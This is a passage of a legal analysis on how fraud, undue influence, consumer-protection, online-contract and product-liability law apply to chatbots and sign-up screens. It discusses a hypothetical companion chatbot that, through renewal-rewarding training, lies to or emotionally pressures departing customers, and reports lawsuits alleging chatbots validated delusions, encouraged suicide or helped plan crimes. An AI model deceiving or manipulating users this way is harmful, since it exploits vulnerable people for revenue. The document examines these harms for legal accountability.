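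Unconscionability allows a court to refuse to enforce all or part of a contract that combines an unfair process with unfair terms. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a store in Washington sold goods on installment contracts that kept a balance due on every item until the customer had paid for all of them. Ora Lee Williams fell behind after buying a stereo, and the store tried to repossess things she had been buying since 1957. A federal appeals court held that judges need not enforce a contract if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favored the other. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether her contracts met that test.

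The companion chatbot's customer would have trouble identifying an unfair term. She pays the same price as everyone else, and courts judge a contract as it stood when the parties made it, which was before the chatbot sent its replies. The doctrine could help with reply D if the contract barred her from leaving until she completed any questionnaire the chatbot set. A court could strike out that clause, but it would not normally award her damages. The doctrine would not help with reply B, where the process may be unfair but the terms are not.

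### Whose intent counts

In all of these claims, a court has to decide whether the chatbot's words count as the company's. *Moffatt* suggests that they do. Fraud also requires a guilty state of mind, which is harder to find if nobody wrote the words. Suppose that training rewarded the companion chatbot for renewals, and it began falsely telling departing customers that their chats would disappear. No employee would have chosen that statement or, at first, known about it.

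She may not need to prove intent if she only wants her money back, since courts generally let people undo an agreement they made because of a material misrepresentation, even an innocent one. To get damages for fraud, she must prove that somebody knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

A court could call a chatbot's false statements reckless if, for example, the developer's tests showed that it told one in fifty departing customers something false about deletion, and the developer released it anyway. But every developer knows its chatbot sometimes makes false statements. Treating that general knowledge as enough could make almost any error fraud, while requiring knowledge of the specific falsehood would give developers a reason not to test. This incentive is reduced by the rule that a speaker is reckless if it asserts something without knowing whether it is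 true. Under that rule, a company might be reckless because it never tested its chatbot's confident statements about deletion.

A plaintiff could also rely on the operator's instructions. An order to tell departing customers that their chats will vanish is good evidence of fraud, but most instructions are probably less specific. In the book experiment, for example, models instructed only to promote titles occasionally made false claims about them. An operator could honestly say that it asked for salesmanship, not lies. The plaintiff could answer that the operator gave the order knowing that lies would sometimes result, but she would then be relying on its knowledge rather than its instructions. If the behavior came entirely from training, there may be no relevant instruction.

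A court could instead treat the chatbot like an employee. An employer is generally liable for a lie that a salesperson tells on the job to close a sale, even if no manager knew of it. The analogy seems fair, because the company chose to have a chatbot deal with its customers and keeps the money. But the law can attribute a lying employee's state of mind to the employer, and a chatbot has no state of mind, at least in the ordinary sense. Carroll and colleagues' definition of intent, which looks at a system's incentives, could serve as a substitute, but it could expose a careful company to punitive damages even though no person there did anything wrong.

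Courts may also attribute an AI system's actions to its user. In 2026 a federal appeals court considered Amazon's claim that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with its AI shopping assistant. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court found, on the record before it, that the user rather than Perplexity accessed Amazon's website, using the assistant as a tool. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the finding depended on the system's architecture, because Perplexity's servers never directly accessed Amazon's. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

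That reasoning should not protect the companion chatbot's operator. The shopper used an assistant to deal with someone else's website, whereas the chatbot misled the woman herself. But a company that sells an assistant for booking hotels might argue that any false statement came from the customer's own tool. Courts will probably settle such questions separately for each statute and each type of product, so a ruling about access to a website may be of little help in deciding who intended a lie.

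### The reasonable-consumer standard

Consumer-protection statutes avoid most of the difficulty over intent because the test is only whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Dickinson describes a similar European Union rule as protecting an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Reply C would almost certainly violate either standard, whether it came from an instruction, a training reward or a random error.

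Reply D could be deceptive if customers would reasonably believe they had to answer the questions when answering was optional. Dickinson thinks a design that makes an optional step seem compulsory crosses the line from persuasion to compulsion, because the user consents "voluntarily" while misunderstanding the facts.

The statutes also help with the chatbot that recommends running shoes without mentioning that the maker pays for recommendations. In its guidelines, the Federal Trade Commission tells social-media influencers to disclose any "material connection" with a brand, including payment and free products. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot whose users expect impartial advice.

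This standard comes from legislatures, not the common law, and legislatures also decide who may enforce it and what a successful plaintiff receives. A state's highest court would have to change the common law to remove the intent requirement from fraud as well. The statutes support Dickinson's view that general laws can govern new technology, but they are weaker evidence that judges could have governed it without legislatures.

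The standard protects reasonable consumers, which is a particular weakness when it is applied to chatbots. Dickinson notes that data-driven technology helps scammers find the people most likely to believe them. A chatbot that adapts to its user could tell one confused man something that would fool almost nobody else. The Commission partly addresses this by judging a practice aimed at a particular group from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group, so the makers of an app for lonely people could not defend it by pointing to how a skeptic would react. But the confused man may be easier to fool than a reasonable member of his group. The older form of fraud could protect him, but he would have to prove intent.

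Reply B may be deceptive if reasonable users of companion apps believe that a chatbot can be hurt, but not if they know it cannot and feel guilty anyway. The Federal Trade Commission Act also prohibits unfair practices, defined as those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Many unwanted monthly fees might add up to a substantial injury, but the company would argue that each customer could have avoided the fees by canceling despite the plea.

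### Truthful emotional pressure

A more careful version of reply B would be very hard to challenge. The chatbot asks about her mother's operation, reminds her of an evening she called the best of her year, and adds that it has one more thing to tell her. Fraud and the statutory ban on deception do not apply, because everything it says is true and it conceals nothing she would need to know. It makes no threat, so there is no duress, and the price is fair, so she has no unfair term to challenge as unconscionable. That leaves undue influence, which requires her to show both unusual weakness and pressure that approaches coercion.

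The doctrines are also poorly suited to catching the most effective tactics. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, arousing people's curiosity delayed their departure more than begging them to stay. A judge applying *Odorizzi* would be far more likely to condemn the begging, because it is more obviously oppressive.

Courts could extend undue influence to cover more of this conduct. *Odorizzi* itself went somewhat beyond earlier rulings. The California Court of Appeal acknowledged that courts had rarely set aside a bargain won by persuasion without misrepresentation, but it reasoned that excessive strength on one side should logically have the same consequences as weakness on the other. A company that tests thousands of phrasings, and whose chatbot draws on a year of a user's confidences, may have that kind of strength even against someone of normal resilience. This argument seems reasonable,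 but a judge who accepted it would have to explain why it did not also apply to the saleswoman with the dress, who might know her regular customers very well.

Dickinson objects to European rules that could reach truthful persuasion, so he would probably not regard the gap as a defect. If truthful pressure ought to be lawful, the doctrines should not prohibit it. But then his second premise is true partly because he treats any conduct the doctrines don't cover as fair. Anyone who thinks the company wronged the woman in the careful version of reply B must either reject that premise or persuade a court to protect a customer who knew the facts and faced no threat, but could not bring herself to say goodbye.

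## How courts have judged the design of online agreements

The companion chatbot customer's claim for breach of contract depends partly on whether she accepted the company's terms when she signed up. American courts have been deciding such questions for more than twenty years, usually about a screen with a button and a link to terms that the customer never opened. Their rulings are the fullest record of judges assessing interface design, so they are the best available test of Dickinson's third premise, that courts can refine the line between fair and wrongful design case by case.

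Most of these disputes start when a customer sues a company, often on behalf of many other customers, and the company responds that its terms require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator hears each customer's claim separately. Federal law requires courts to enforce an arbitration clause if the customer agreed to it, and state contract law determines whether she did. The judge therefore has to examine the sign-up screen before considering the original complaint, which might be about gym fees or unwanted phone calls.

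### Kinds of online agreement and the two-part test

Courts classify online agreements by how the user supposedly accepts them. They name the types after the shrink-wrap on boxed software, which buyers tore open to accept the license inside. *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, describes four types, including browsewraps, clickwraps and scrollwraps. In a browsewrap, the company treats anyone who uses its website as having accepted the terms, which may be behind a link that few people notice. Courts consistently refuse to enforce these. In a clickwrap, the user must tick a box or press a button to agree, and courts routinely enforce the terms. A scrollwrap makes the user scroll through the full terms first, and courts usually enforce those too.

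The sign-in wrap lies between these extremes and causes most of the litigation. The screen displays a notice that signing up or buying counts as accepting linked terms, and the user then presses a button she would have had to press anyway. Courts enforce the terms only if the company proves two things. First, the notice was reasonably conspicuous, so that a court can fairly assume a reasonably prudent internet user would have seen it. Judges look at the size, color and position of the text and at the kind of transaction, because people opening an account are more likely to expect terms than people buying a pair of socks. Second, the user did something that unambiguously showed her assent.

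The test adapts an old principle of contract law that agreement depends on what people's conduct would reasonably mean to others, not on what they privately intended. The Sixth Circuit's *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026) gives the example of a customer who signs a paper headed "contract" at a car dealership and is bound by its terms even if he doesn't read them. But a company cannot create a contract by hiding terms in a document that nobody would recognize as a contract.

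### From Netscape to Fluent

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), Netscape had put the notice of its license terms below the button for downloading its software. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this did not give users adequate notice, and said that online contracts, like paper ones, require both sides to show assent. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). It held that a link to the bookseller's terms was not adequate notice, even near a button the customer had to press, if nothing indicated that pressing the button meant agreement.

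In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the Second Circuit enforced the terms of a sign-in wrap, mainly because the screen had so little to distract users from the notice. The screen had fields for credit card details, a large "REGISTER" button and links to other ways of paying. Below those links, a small notice told users that by creating an account they agreed to the terms, which were linked in blue.

*Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) concerned a much busier page. A marketing company named Fluent offered gift cards and free samples in return for contact details. Its notice was in tiny gray type, with the link underlined but no different in color, while pictures and larger text drew attention away from it. The Ninth Circuit found the notice inconspicuous. It also found that users had not shown assent, because the notice said "I understand and agree" without saying that pressing the "Continue"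 button meant agreeing. The court said Fluent could easily have fixed this second problem by adding words such as "By clicking the Continue >> button, you agree".

Over the next two years, the Ninth Circuit enforced sign-in wraps used by Ticketmaster, a running-shoe retailer and a *Game of Thrones* phone game. All three stated what pressing the button meant. But the court warned in the Ticketmaster case that this type of agreement "invites second-guessing" and that a clickwrap was safer.

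### *Chabolla* and *Godun*

In January 2020, Katherine Chabolla bought a month of access to gyms and fitness classes from ClassPass for $39, on a plan that would renew at $79 a month. ClassPass stopped charging her when the pandemic closed California's gyms, then started again about a year later. She sued under California's consumer laws, and ClassPass tried to send the dispute to arbitration. Three of its sign-up screens had mentioned the Terms of Use in small gray type, with the link in blue.

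She had to enter her email address on the first screen. The notice there correctly named the buttons that counted as agreement, but it appeared below a second button, for signing up through Facebook. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that someone who had typed in an email address would press "Continue" and read no further. The second screen was for her name. Its notice stated that she agreed "by signing up", but the button was again labeled "Continue", so she could not tell which click signed her up. The third screen was for her card details. Its notice used the words "I agree" but did not connect them to the button, which was labeled "Redeem now", and a question about gift cards just above the notice made the meaning of "redeem" even less clear. The majority wrote that "three faulty notices do not equal a proper one", rejecting ClassPass's argument that anyone who had gone through all three screens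 would understand what she was doing.

The reasoning about the second and third screens follows *Berman* closely. The reasoning about the first screen is harder to reconcile with earlier rulings, because Uber's notice also appeared below options that many users would not need. The majority compared ClassPass's first screen with Ticketmaster's and Fluent's, but not with Uber's.

Seven weeks later, the Ninth Circuit's *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025) considered several versions of one payment page. JustAnswer connects people with experts who answer their questions. Customers paid $1 to $5 to ask a question, and the payment enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. One plaintiff had seen a small gray notice on a gray background, some distance from the button. Another had seen more readable text, but it was still small and in the wrong place. Three others had seen a pre-ticked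 box beside a sentence beginning "I agree", and a button labeled "Connect now".

None of these versions created a contract. The court did not need to decide whether customers would have noticed the sentence in the last version, because the sentence did not state that pressing "Connect now" meant agreement. The court added that the result might have been different if JustAnswer had left the box for customers to tick themselves.

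*Godun* made the second part of the test almost a rule. A sign-in wrap must state which action counts as agreement, and neither the button's label nor the general context can replace that statement. The first part of the test remains a standard. The court said it had no checklist for designers and repeated a California court's remark that "even minor differences" in design may matter. Judges had moved part of a standard toward a rule by ruling on one screen after another, roughly as Dickinson describes.

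But Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, argued in a separate concurrence that the rule was a mistake. He wrote that traditional contract law requires no "magic words" and that agreement depends only on what a person's conduct reasonably means. He noted that in a 2023 case about the payment company Klarna, the Second Circuit had accepted an "I agree" notice with no "by clicking" clause and had suggested that California law would allow it. "We got it wrong, the Second Circuit got it right," he wrote. Both federal courts are interpreting state law, so California's highest court could settle the disagreement for that state. In the meantime, according to the concurrence, state courts seeking consistency with federal courts may adopt a requirement that federal judges invented.

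### One company, opposite results

Lindsey Blackburn also sued ClassPass, because credits she had paid for expired before she used them. She had joined in 2019, left in early 2020 and rejoined in December 2023. In April 2026, Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California sent her claims to arbitration in *Blackburn v. ClassPass USA LLC*. As a trial judge in the Ninth Circuit, he had to follow *Chabolla* unless he could distinguish it.

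| Screen | Wording of the notice | Buttons | Did the terms bind her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chabolla, 2020: email address | "By clicking 'Sign up with Facebook' or 'Continue,' I agree" | "Continue", with "Sign up with Facebook" below it | No, the notice was too easy to miss |
| Chabolla, 2020: name | "By signing up you agree" | "Continue" | No, it was unclear which click signed her up |
| Chabolla, 2020: payment | "I agree" | "Redeem now" | No, the notice named no action |
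| Blackburn, 2019: new account | "If you sign up through Facebook, you agree" | "Continue with Facebook" | Yes |
| Blackburn, 2019: checkout | "By clicking the Redeem now button, I agree" | "Redeem now" or "G Pay" | Yes, though the judge called the wording "curious" |
| Blackburn, 2023: return to ClassPass | "By clicking the button below, I agree" | "Buy with G Pay" or "Pay with card" | Yes |

Orrick distinguished *Chabolla* mainly because Blackburn's first screen had the heading "Sign Up", while Chabolla had no indication that she was signing up. He added that Blackburn had created an account and should have expected terms to come with it. The heading is a weak basis for distinguishing the cases, because the notice on that screen referred to signing up but the button was labeled "Continue with Facebook". The same kind of mismatch made ClassPass's second screen inadequate in *Chabolla*.

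In *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, the law professor Eric Goldman compares this area of law to Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He points out that Orrick never cited *Godun*, and that a judge who wanted to could have found fault with each of Blackburn's screens.

The results are easier to defend than the reasons Orrick gave. Blackburn's two checkout screens contained the "By clicking" clause that was missing from Chabolla's payment screen and is essential under *Godun*. Orrick could have relied on the 2023 screen alone, but he would still have had to find a bold gray link conspicuous and answer Blackburn's objection that the notice mentioned "the button" when there were two buttons. He sensibly answered that a customer can press only one of them.

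ClassPass used the clause in one checkout in May 2019 and left it out of another the following January, two years before the court in *Berman* told websites to include it. It was selling much the same thing in both, but it won the case over the first checkout and lost the one over the second because of those few words. ClassPass probably gave the wording little thought, and it could not have foreseen how much would depend on it.

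### Above or below the button

Two appeals courts reached opposite results in 2026 on screens that put the notice of terms below the button. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC*, Roger Tejon had subscribed to a video service from a page headed "Choose your plan". The page had two large red buttons, for yearly and monthly plans, and below them small gray text with an underlined link to the terms. He later sued Zeus, alleging that it had given his viewing history to a social media company. The majority, applying Florida law, held that the terms did not bind him, partly because users have no reason to look beyond the button they want.

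Judge Branch dissented. She thought a reasonably prudent person "would not have missed" the link, which was underlined, light gray on black, and near the middle of an uncluttered page. She also thought the red buttons next to it made it more noticeable.

The majority also criticized Zeus for not mentioning arbitration on the page itself. This requirement seems doubtful. Goldman, in *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation*, objects that it would require a company to mention every term a customer might someday dispute. Fluent's notice in *Berman* failed even though it mentioned arbitration.

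Michael Dahdah used LowerMyBills.com to look into refinancing his mortgage. Below a large green "Calculate" button was a notice in very small type that clicking meant consenting to the site's terms, which were linked in bright blue. Rocket Mortgage, an affiliated company, later called him at least eight times in four days, sometimes as early as five in the morning, although he said he had put his number on a Do Not Call registry. He sued, and the Sixth Circuit sent the dispute to arbitration. The court considered how cluttered the page was, how close the notice was to the button, whether the type or color drew attention to it, and whether people would expect terms in such a transaction. The notice's position directly below the button counted in the company's favor.

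The Sixth Circuit called this a "close question" and noted that trial judges in Michigan had split on it. Goldman complains in *The Sixth Circuit Wades Into Online TOS Formation* that the court applied California law but ignored *Godun*. The omission may not have affected the result, since LowerMyBills did tell users that clicking the button meant consent.

The law firm Proskauer argues that the two decisions do not necessarily conflict, because the courts applied different states' laws to different screens. This reasonably explains the different results. LowerMyBills used a blue link and specified which click would signal agreement, while Zeus used a gray link and said only "by subscribing". The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile, because a designer could read both opinions and still not know whether to put a notice just below the button.

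Some cases are much easier to decide, such as *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, in which a federal trial court in Pennsylvania ruled in May 2026 on two screens from a financial services app. According to Proskauer, the 2019 screen linked to the terms but did not say what counted as accepting them, so users who pressed "Continue" were not bound by them. The 2025 screen displayed the terms and said that pressing "I agree" accepted them. Two of the three remaining plaintiffs had pressed it, and the judge paused their claims for arbitration. The third had seen only the older screen and could continue in court. Cleo has appealed.

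In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc.* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit applied both parts of the test to SimpliSafe, which sells home alarms. The notice on SimpliSafe's purchase page was small and gray, with a wide gap between it and the "Place order" button. Just above it, a warning that the website would save the customer's card details was in larger, navy blue italics. The court drew the reasonable inference that SimpliSafe knew how to make text stand out and had not done so for its terms.

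Customers then enrolled in a trial of the monitoring service. The first two forms stated that customers agreed "by submitting this number", but the button was labeled "Next", so customers might have thought they weren't submitting anything until the end of the process. Those forms also failed. Both sides accepted that one plaintiff had agreed to the terms on a later form, and his claims went to arbitration. The ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent, but it shows judges applying the rule from *Godun* with little difficulty.

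### What the courts have achieved

Judges have settled the clearest cases by applying a general principle about assent, with no statute on how to lay out a screen. A company usually loses if it relies on a browsewrap and wins if it uses a clickwrap. For the screens in between, courts across the country ask similar questions about clutter, distance, color and wording. They have also dealt with details that a legislature would probably not have foreseen, such as a confusing question about gift cards. In *Plata v. Lands' End* (2025), the link to the terms did not work, and the Ninth Circuit held that there was no contract.

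Lawyers have turned the rulings into advice for companies. National Law Review's *From Click to Contract* (2026) recommends putting the notice near the button, making the link obvious, saying that clicking means acceptance and keeping a record of each version of the screen. After *Chabolla*, the law firm Fenwick's *That's a Wrap* suggested matching the words of the notice to the words on the button. This advice does not prove that companies have changed their screens, although Cleo's 2025 screen is clearly better than its 2019 one.

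All this supports Dickinson's premise. It also suggests that courts developing law on steering might start with a general test, then identify relevant factors, and eventually set a few firm requirements. But this process has taken more than two decades for online agreements, which raise a much narrower question than whether a chatbot has treated someone fairly.

### Bybee's objection

Judge Jay Bybee dissented in *Chabolla* because he thought the majority had made the law unpredictable. ClassPass's screens looked to him much like ones the Ninth Circuit had already approved, and he warned that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results". In his view, companies that had redesigned their websites to follow earlier opinions could no longer rely on those opinions. He expected the companies to switch to clickwraps and scrollwraps. He wrote that this might be good policy, but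 that it was up to legislatures to require it.

Later rulings partly support his view. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit’s Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, describes three rulings that the Ninth Circuit issued within ten days that August, two of which reversed trial judges. In one reversal, the trial judge had refused to enforce the terms of the website Millionaire Match even though the user had ticked a box marked "Agree". In the other, the court enforced a notice used by the streaming service Yippee, and Goldman could not see why it succeeded when the notices in *Chabolla* and *Godun* had failed.

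The design of Yippee's notice explains fairly well why Yippee won. The notice said "By clicking below, you agree", had a bright blue link, and appeared directly above the button. Appeals also make the law look more disordered than it is, because parties are more likely to fight over close cases than clear ones. Still, in each of the ClassPass, Zeus, Yippee and LowerMyBills cases, judges who had the precedents in front of them reached opposite conclusions about the same page. A designer without legal training is unlikely to judge such pages more reliably.

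The uncertainty harms companies here less than it harmed Montana's drivers, because they can easily avoid it by using a checkbox. In *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, Goldman disagrees with the majority in *Chabolla* but has little sympathy for ClassPass, because it could have added one more click at checkout with minimal effect on sales. An unpredictable standard would be more of a burden for most kinds of steering, which have no similar safeguard. For example, no particular wording would guarantee that a companion chatbot's plea to a departing customer was fair.

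### Judges' guesses about users

Goldman's other main criticism is that courts cite no evidence for their claims about what users notice and expect. He says this of *Blackburn*, *Dahdah*, and both the majority and the dissent in *Tejon*. The criticism seems right. Bybee argued in *Chabolla* that a prudent user would notice ClassPass's link because people in the 2020s see "Terms of Use" everywhere. Goldman replied that people become blind to notices they see everywhere. Both arguments are plausible, and neither the majority nor the dissent in *Chabolla* cited data that could show which is correct.

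Court procedure makes the problem worse. Under California law, when nobody disputes what the screen looked like, the judge decides what an ordinary person would notice. The Sixth Circuit admitted that one might expect a jury to decide this. One or more judges therefore look at a screenshot and imagine how an ordinary person would see it. They already know that the screen contains a notice and that the case depends on it, so it is hard for them to judge how easily a person in a hurry would miss it.

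An experiment could help a court judge whether a notice is obvious. A company could show the page to several hundred people, let them finish the purchase, and then ask whether they had agreed to any terms. If nine in ten had missed the notice, a judge would find it difficult to call it obvious. But the answers would not decide the case, because "reasonably prudent" describes how careful people ought to be, and a court would still have to say how many of them must notice.

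Judges would probably guess less accurately about chatbots than about websites, which they have used for decades. The effects of a persuasive conversation are less familiar and can be surprising. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, most readers chose a sponsored book despite labels that a judge relying on common sense might well have expected to protect them.

### Binding terms and fair design

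In these rulings, courts decide whether terms bind a customer. If a company's screen fails the test, the company cannot enforce its terms against her, but they do not penalize it for steering her. Chabolla won only the right to continue her lawsuit, and the Ninth Circuit said that ClassPass's billing practices were not at issue in the appeal. The customers in *Godun* alleged that JustAnswer had enrolled them in a subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel, but the court did not decide whether that was lawful.

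A screen that passes the courts' test may do very little for customers. A clear checkbox is enough even if nobody who ticks it reads the terms, which may take away the right to sue in court. Companies therefore have a good reason to make it clear that terms exist, but less reason to explain their contents clearly. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *3 Recent Court Wins Show How Well-Built Website Terms Can Defeat Class* (2026) presents good screens as a defense against class actions. The two plaintiffs in the Cleo case pressed "I agree" after the lawsuit had begun, which moved their own claims out of court, where a ruling on them might have become a precedent.

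The woman with the companion chatbot would gain little from a perfectly designed sign-up screen. The screen would settle which terms applied to her, but it would not affect whether the chatbot could later plead with her to stay.

The test would be more useful if the chatbot itself asked her to accept a new plan. The second part fits a conversation well, since a court could require the chatbot to state that answering "yes" means paying for another month. The first part fits less well, because type size, color and distance from a button matter little in a chat where every message looks the same. A chatbot could bury the price in the middle of a long, affectionate message, or mention it just after she had written about her mother's illness. A court could still ask whether a reasonable user would have noticed the price, but two decades of rulings about gray type and blue links would be little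 help in deciding.

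## The first lawsuits over chatbot behaviour

Courts have much less experience judging chatbot conversations than sign-up screens. Since 2024, injured users and bereaved families have filed a growing number of lawsuits that blame what a chatbot wrote for a suicide, a delusion or an act of violence. Most of these suits rely at least partly on product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. Under product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive or pressure the user. Proving that intent is the hardest part of suing a company for fraud when no employee wrote the words.

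### Design defects and safer alternatives

A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even when the factory built every copy as planned. American courts use two main tests, and the states differ on which one applies.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to dangers that people can judge from everyday experience. Drivers know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but the plaintiff's complaint was about how the car's floor held up when a collision tore a wheel loose, which ordinary drivers have no experience to judge.

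The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The argument usually centers on a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the manufacturer could have made at acceptable cost without spoiling the product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law generally requires the plaintiff to prove that such a design existed. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff has only had to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Florida's highest court kept the consumer-expectations test in 2015 and declined to require proof of an alternative design.

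Both tests are hard to apply to chatbots. Ordinary people have only a few years' experience of chatbots, and their expectations are changing. If everyone came to expect a chatbot's pleas, those pleas might pass the consumer-expectations test, just as they might no longer count as concealed. The risk-utility test avoids this problem but requires someone to describe a safer chatbot.

Some safer designs, such as age checks, daily limits or a button for reporting bad replies, would not change what the chatbot writes. Others would, through a filter, different standing instructions or retraining with different rewards. A plaintiff can sometimes show that a filter was feasible by pointing to one the company already uses. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests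 for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because refusing to reproduce a song does the user little harm, while cutting off someone in despair could itself be dangerous.

It is hard to prove that retraining a chatbot would have prevented a particular harmful reply. An expert could run the old and new versions through the same prompts thousands of times and compare how often each gave a harmful reply, but this would not show what the new version would have written to the plaintiff. Courts face a similar problem when someone takes a drug and develops a disease that other people get without it. Many accept statistical evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk, because it then probably caused any given patient's illness. By the same reasoning, if retraining would have cut harmful replies from five conversations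 in a hundred to one, it would probably have prevented the reply that the plaintiff received.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on an injury blamed on a chatbot is the *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The companies had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before either side presented evidence, so she had to assume that the allegations were true and made no findings about what had happened.

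Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. According to the complaint, he felt he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family, quit the basketball team and started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told the character he could come home to it right away, and the character urged him to. He killed himself moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

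| Claim | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Went ahead | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design |
| Failure to warn | Went ahead | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger |
| Negligence | Went ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Breach of a statute protecting minors online | Went ahead | Neither side properly argued whether the chats fell under it |
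| Deceptive and unfair practices | Went ahead | Characters claimed to be real people, and Sewell allegedly believed them |
| Unjust enrichment | Went ahead | The defendants allegedly received fees and data, perhaps without giving enough in return |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia |

The companies argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and earlier judges had rejected product liability claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida trial court had held that Lyft's app was a product in a suit by an injured man who claimed that it distracted a driver, because his claim arose from the app and not from any idea in it. Conway drew the same distinction. She treated the lack of age checks, the missing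 reporting tools and the characters' human mannerisms as design, and the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content. Garcia could sue over the design, since the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

That reasoning is too broad. It would turn any complaint about content into one about design, because every message in an app depends on the app's design. An age check might well have kept Sewell away from the characters, but a 14-year-old needs that protection only if the characters' messages are dangerous. His last exchange also shows the limits of a filter, because neither he nor the character mentioned suicide.

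Garcia argued that the company had a special duty to protect her son, like the duty a hospital owes to a patient in its custody. Judge Conway found no authority for this and based the duty of care on foreseeable risk instead. A customer who argued that months of confiding in a companion chatbot gave the company a special duty toward her would probably meet the same objection.

The order also let Garcia pursue Google, partly as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied computing services tailored to Character AI's needs. Goldman fears in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that any developer who supplies a model for other companies' chatbots could now be strictly liable for the results. The order is somewhat narrower, because it depends on Google's alleged part in building this particular product.

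The parties settled, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the order. The order does not bind other courts, and it decided only that most of the claims were plausible enough to continue. Lawyers still treat it as important. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents it as extending to chatbots the reasoning that courts had developed for social media.

### The suits against OpenAI

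After Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. On the day they filed, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

Similar suits followed. In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered their coordination, which puts cases with common questions before one judge without merging them. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Murphy paused them all until a trial judge took over. His order settled only where and how the cases would proceed, although National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning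 Has Arrived* (2026) says one of them "will rewrite AI laws".

One of the coordinated cases concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that the lawsuit on her behalf alleges ChatGPT agreed with him that a printer was spying on him and that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's vents. ChatGPT also allegedly told him that his enemies were "terrified of what happens if you succeed". The publicly available chats contain no discussion of killing anyone.

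Soelberg's own estate brought a separate case in federal court. OpenAI argued that it duplicated the state case and should be dismissed or paused. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his explanation that there was "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter". The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he thought the allegations different enough for both cases to continue. His ruling lets a federal and a state court consider the same conversations at once. It does not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

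On the same day, another judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The plaintiff, his former girlfriend, alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fueled his delusions about her. A court can act within days when the remedy is as simple as locking an account. An order to make ChatGPT less willing to agree with delusional people would take much longer to write, and a judge could not easily check whether OpenAI had obeyed it.

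In other suits, the harm depends more on what a user chose to do. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to kill her husband. In both cases OpenAI can argue that the user's crime, not the chatbot, caused the injury.

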